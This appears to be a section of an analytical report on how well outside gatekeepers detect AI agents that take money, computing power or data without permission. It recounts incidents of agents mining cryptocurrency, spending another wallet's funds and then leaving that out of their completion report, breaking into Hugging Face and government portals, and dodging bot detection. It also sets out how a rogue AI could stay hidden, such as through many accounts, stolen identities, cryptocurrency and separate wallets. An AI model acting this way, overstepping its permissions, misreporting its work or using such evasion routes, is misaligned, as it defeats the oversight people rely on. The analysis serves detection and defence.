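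The organisers of API Trade did not use their own identities. They hired people by email, stole other people's names, and never met their bankers or helpers. When the commission went to court after four years, it still did not know who they were. An AI could in principle do the same, but it would take on some of the risks it avoids by working alone. Hired people can talk, and people whose names it stole may find out. Invented people can fail an identity check, although the tests of the American health insurance marketplace showed that they often get through in the end.

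## What AI agents have done so far and who noticed

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps. Since late 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported agents that took money, computing power or data without permission. Most of these cases were intrusions, in which an agent broke into a system to finish the task it was working on. Few came close to gathering resources through many small accounts and purchases. The intrusions are still useful evidence about gatekeepers because a break-in is much easier to notice than a $40 cloud bill.

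### Mining, a stranger's wallet and new accounts

ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency during its training although nobody had asked it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), the project's paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in from outside or a badly configured server.

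But the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had also opened a connection that could let an outside computer get past the firewall.

The firewall detected the mining, unsurprisingly, because mining traffic is distinctive. But the team could not tell from the alerts alone that an AI was responsible. They needed the training logs, which no outside gatekeeper would have had. The paper does not report how long the mining went on before the first alert or how much was mined. It describes the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error, so the incident is not evidence that ROME was accumulating resources for later use. ROME also used its developer's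 own servers, so the warning reached the victim and there were no separate accounts to link.

The OpenAI research model that spent test cryptocurrency in June 2026 left much less to notice. It was updating a trading prototype and had to install programs on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. This costs a small fee, but OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet. According to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, the model tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 addresses that anyone could unlock with commonly used recovery phrases, and paid from one that held enough.

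The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model considered in its logged reasoning whether it had permission, and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no real value. The model then told OpenAI that it had completed the task, but did not mention the wallet.

OpenAI found the payment 91 days later, after expanding its internal monitoring. The payment had been on a public blockchain throughout, but nobody had a reason to look at it. The wallet's owner remains unidentified and may never have missed the tokens. Of all the incidents, this one most resembles a single payment in a low-profile scheme, because it was small and did its victim no harm. Apparently only the developer flagged it.

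In another case, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model GPT-5.6 Sol registered with outside companies that provide internet addresses and connections. OpenAI reports that AISI considered this unsanctioned. The model was trying to complete the test, so this was hardly a case of accumulating resources, but it did succeed in opening accounts at real companies.

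UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models in the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining computing power and money than at copying themselves onto computers and staying there. The report cautioned that the tests were simplified and that success in them might not carry over to the real world.

### Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

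Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. It had also found the same storage account and one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation, it said.

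Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence and connected it within a day of comparing notes, which supports the case for pooling records. But they compared notes only because Hugging Face had published what it knew and OpenAI had an alert of its own to explain. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

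Hugging Face had at least recognised that its attacker was an AI. Its announcement, quoted in mtslive's *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" but said that the language model was unknown. The attack's speed and scale presumably helped. In a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, 700 of which joined the attack. Investigators would not have the clue of speed and scale if an AI used a thousand separate accounts and paid the bills on each.

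The Australian government learned that an OpenAI model had broken into one of its portals only because OpenAI told it. On 18 June, the model, which was in training, was researching public information about medicines when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached non-public files, although the portal holds no individual medical records, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model also gained write access to file servers. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in.

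The portal's systems may have recorded everything, but apparently nobody there recognised an intrusion. In *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which OpenAI models that were supposed to look up public data forged access tokens and copied non-public records.

A volunteer did better than the portal at noticing agents. On DSEwiki, a German website that anyone can edit, agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names they had given themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). That is only about five messages per name. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator noticed the messages in June and began deleting them, and that the agents responded by creating backup pages.

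OpenAI staff visited the wiki after the posting stopped. But according to a later SiliconANGLE article, the company had classed the behaviour as a research question, not a security problem, and the public heard about it only when outside researchers published their findings in September. The people best able to attribute the accounts to an AI did so but told nobody outside the company, so a bank or cloud provider dealing with the same agents would have learned nothing from OpenAI's discovery.

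### Cases that outsiders found in public records

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found more cases by examining thousands of requests that agents had sent through a public web-scanning service. In late May, agents tried seven times to get past the security of the University of New Mexico's digital library, and a few days later they tried 12 times at Data USA, a site for public statistics. Transluce found no evidence that any attempt succeeded.

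In June, agents looking for data on medicines ran into anti-bot measures on the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The bot detection worked, but the agents responded by moving to a less protected test version of the site, where they downloaded a public file.

Transluce published these findings on 23 September, three to four months after the events. Nolan reports that Transluce had strong evidence of similar activity from March 2026 and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found activity in mid-September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls. The latest traces seemed to come from failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and to trade. These attempts would be closer to gathering money than anything else on Transluce's list, but an attempt to trade might just as well have been part of an assigned task.

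The security company Asymmetric Security then found 55 more websites that OpenAI's agents had probed between March and September. The search took 48 hours and used only public data, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). Some agents had tried to create accounts, and some had tried to erase or hide records of what they did.

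Much of the evidence had therefore been available for months, and finding it took only two days once somebody knew what to look for. Soon after the Hugging Face breach, the blogger linch suspected in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that other serious incidents had gone unnoticed. Later discoveries partly support this, though most were minor. The total is still unknown. Estimating how many sites both groups missed would require knowing how many both found, but Asymmetric counted only sites that weren't already on the public list.

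### Who noticed, and how soon

| Incident | What the agents took or reached | Who noticed, and by what signal | Delay | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 | Computing power for mining | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, from network traffic | Not published | Flagged, later attributed to an AI |
| Test cryptocurrency, June 2026 | Tokens with no market value | OpenAI, through expanded monitoring | 91 days | Attributed to an AI, after the money was spent |
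| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Non-public files | OpenAI, which told the government | 84 days until the government knew | Attributed to an AI, after the break-in |
| DSEwiki, mid-2026 | A public site used as a message board | A moderator, from the posts | At most six weeks | Flagged, later linked and attributed to an AI |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Servers, passwords and private code | Hugging Face, then OpenAI from shared traces | 6 days to disclosure, 10 to identification | Linked and attributed to an AI, after the theft |
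| Transluce's cases, May–June 2026 | Mostly failed attempts, one public file | Transluce, from public request logs | 3 to 4 months | Attributed to an AI, some linked to the same group of agents |

Detection was fastest at Hugging Face, which had a serious breach to investigate, and slow wherever the harm was slight or invisible. The human schemes showed much the same pattern. As with those schemes, the table leaves out cases nobody has noticed, so typical delays are probably longer than the ones listed.

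The table includes no banks or payment firms. The agents spent almost no real money, so these incidents barely test the financial institutions an AI would need. Alibaba Cloud's firewall is the only monitor run by a commercial gatekeeper that clearly caught an agent using computing power for its own purposes, and it caught only mining.

Attribution depended heavily on the developers, who could match suspicious activity to their logs. The outside researchers were helped by agents that sometimes identified themselves. If an AI ran on rented computers without its developer's knowledge, as in the thousand-account example, there would be no training log to check, and investigators would have to rely on the gatekeepers' records.

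They would also have to rule out a human criminal. In October 2026, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a malicious agent was searching for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Despite the headline, such an operation is best treated as ordinary crime with a new tool, unless there is evidence that nobody set it up to collect the coins. It shows some of what agents can do but is weak evidence of what they do unprompted.

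Criminals' use of agents makes it harder to tell when an AI is acting on its own. ROME's team suspected an outside break-in even though the traffic came from the team's own servers. As more criminals use agents, investigators who find an AI behind a group of accounts will reasonably assume that a person is directing it, and may stop looking once they have closed the accounts.

### What changes when the operator is an AI

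Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine AI systems that could pay for their own operation and keep running without any human involvement. They argue that most of the necessary parts already exist. Such a system must earn at least as much as it spends, which they write as

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of its computing, tools, fees and failed attempts. To survive attempts to shut it down, it must also start new copies faster than others remove them.

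The second condition is easy to meet if gatekeepers close only a few accounts a month, as in the exposure model. But a firm that links the accounts may close hundreds in a day, and the operator would then have to replace them all while gatekeepers are looking for it.

AI makes it much cheaper to run many accounts. Qu and colleagues mention one system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer. At that price, spending an hour a month on each of the thousand accounts would cost $1,000 a month, or 2.5 per cent of what the accounts spend. Michael Smith, the musician with the fake listeners, had to pay people to open accounts for him. AI labour would not remove the cost of obtaining valid passports to pass identity checks.

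Earning the money is harder. Qu and colleagues cite a test based on real freelance projects in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and newer models should do better. They also cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. About 46 such agents could cover the thousand accounts' monthly bill of $40,000, if the income lasted. But 2,000 posts a week would be easier to spot than a student's hobby project. An AI that could not earn enough honestly would have to steal, and its victims might complain.

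The AI agents observed so far have moved quickly, even though software does not get bored or grow old. At Hugging Face they went from running code on one server to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They had a test to finish, so their speed is weak evidence of how a system with long-term aims would behave. Qu and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that present agents could wait for years, which is that small errors build up over long tasks. A slow scheme gives an unreliable agent more time to make a mistake that exposes it. An AI that expected its developer to find or replace it would also have a reason to hurry.

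Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, and the wiki case is some evidence of this. Within hours of the first report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The agent soon found sites the report had not mentioned. A group he belongs to has since found likely activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers who found the wiki posts also found more affected sites.

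These searches were a form of pooled detection, linking activity on unrelated websites whose owners had shared nothing with one another. They worked even though the average name had posted only five messages. However, the agents had similar tasks and models, and many wrote openly for other agents to read. A system trying to stay hidden would leave less text. The researchers also started from a large known sample, whereas nobody has a sample of accounts from an AI that quietly gathers resources.

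The lack of a legal identity may be an AI's greatest weakness. Qu and colleagues describe an early stage at which an agent has enough money to support itself but still depends on one host or on an account that required somebody's identity. Closing that account can stop the agent, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because a person or program needs only the key to control a wallet.

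Paying in cryptocurrency would let an AI avoid banks' monitoring, but a public blockchain keeps a permanent record of payments, which investigators can search years later. An AI that paid only in cryptocurrency would also have to use cloud providers that accept it. Investigators could concentrate on those providers' customers, a much smaller group in which they would find unusual accounts sooner. This would help only if the providers cooperated, and a firm that chose to sell computing without checking identities may not want to.

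How copies hold their money matters too. Qu and colleagues describe copies that each keep their own wallet, copies that share one, and copies that pay part of their surplus into a common wallet. They think developers will initially prefer a shared or common wallet because it lets them take a profit. Such a wallet would also give investigators a single point where the money meets, much as royalty payments converged on Smith. A system that had escaped its developer would not need to share profits, so it could avoid this by using separate wallets from the start, at least until it needed to combine the money.

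### Ordinary agents and registration

Honest customers increasingly let agents act for them. UK AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an agent make transfers or trades rather than only read data. Qu and colleagues also point to new payment standards, including one from Google, that could let software authorise and make payments without a person involved.

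Bot detection becomes less informative as such agents become more common, but registration could restore some of its value. A registered agent would carry a credential naming the person or company responsible for it, and gatekeepers could treat unregistered software with suspicion.

Suppose a firm has 100 million accounts and can always tell whether software is running an account. An AI runs 1,000 of these accounts without registering them. The table shows how many of the unregistered software-run accounts would be hostile (all figures are invented).

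| Situation | Honest accounts run by unregistered software | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|
| Few customers use agents | 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Ten million customers use agents, none registered | 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten million use agents, 90 per cent registered | 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten million use agents, 99 per cent registered | 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Ordinary agent traffic makes a rogue AI harder to detect, and even a very successful registration scheme for agents would only partly offset this. The scheme would also need nearly everyone to take part. Raising registration from 90 to 99 per cent makes a missing registration ten times stronger as evidence that an account belongs to a rogue AI, but a voluntary scheme that reached half of all agents would barely help.

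An AI could respond to registration by imitating a person closely enough to pass as one. Registration would not directly prevent this, so the firm would have to rely on ordinary bot detection. The AI could also register its agents under real or invented names. The register would let the firm link accounts that share a name, so to avoid being linked the AI would need many names and would have to pass an identity check for each. Registration would then be only as strong as those checks, and the tests with invented insurance applicants suggest they might not be very strong. Registration would at least make it riskier for people to lend their names to an AI, because they would be answerable for what its agents did.

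Banks could also restrict what customers' agents do. A spending limit, or a rule that a person must approve large payments, would protect customers from an agent's expensive mistakes, but neither would affect an account that spends $40 a month. A bank that banned agents completely could again treat the use of software as suspicious, provided it could still recognise it. But honest customers would lose a service they want, and an AI could move to a bank without a ban, much as the agents in Australia moved to the test site.

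Developers can monitor an agent's reasoning, which no bank sees. OpenAI offers a service that reviews what an agent thinks and does, and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. After the wallet incident, OpenAI also began monitoring all traffic in similar training runs and alerting its security staff if a model gets live internet access, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

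A developer's monitoring covers only models that run on its own systems, so it would miss a copy on rented computers. The developer could still help gatekeepers by vouching for the agents it hosts. An agent that no developer vouched for would then deserve a closer look. Many of those agents would be harmless, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) and run it on a rented machine. Their owners would have to register them personally, and the cloud provider would have to check that they had.
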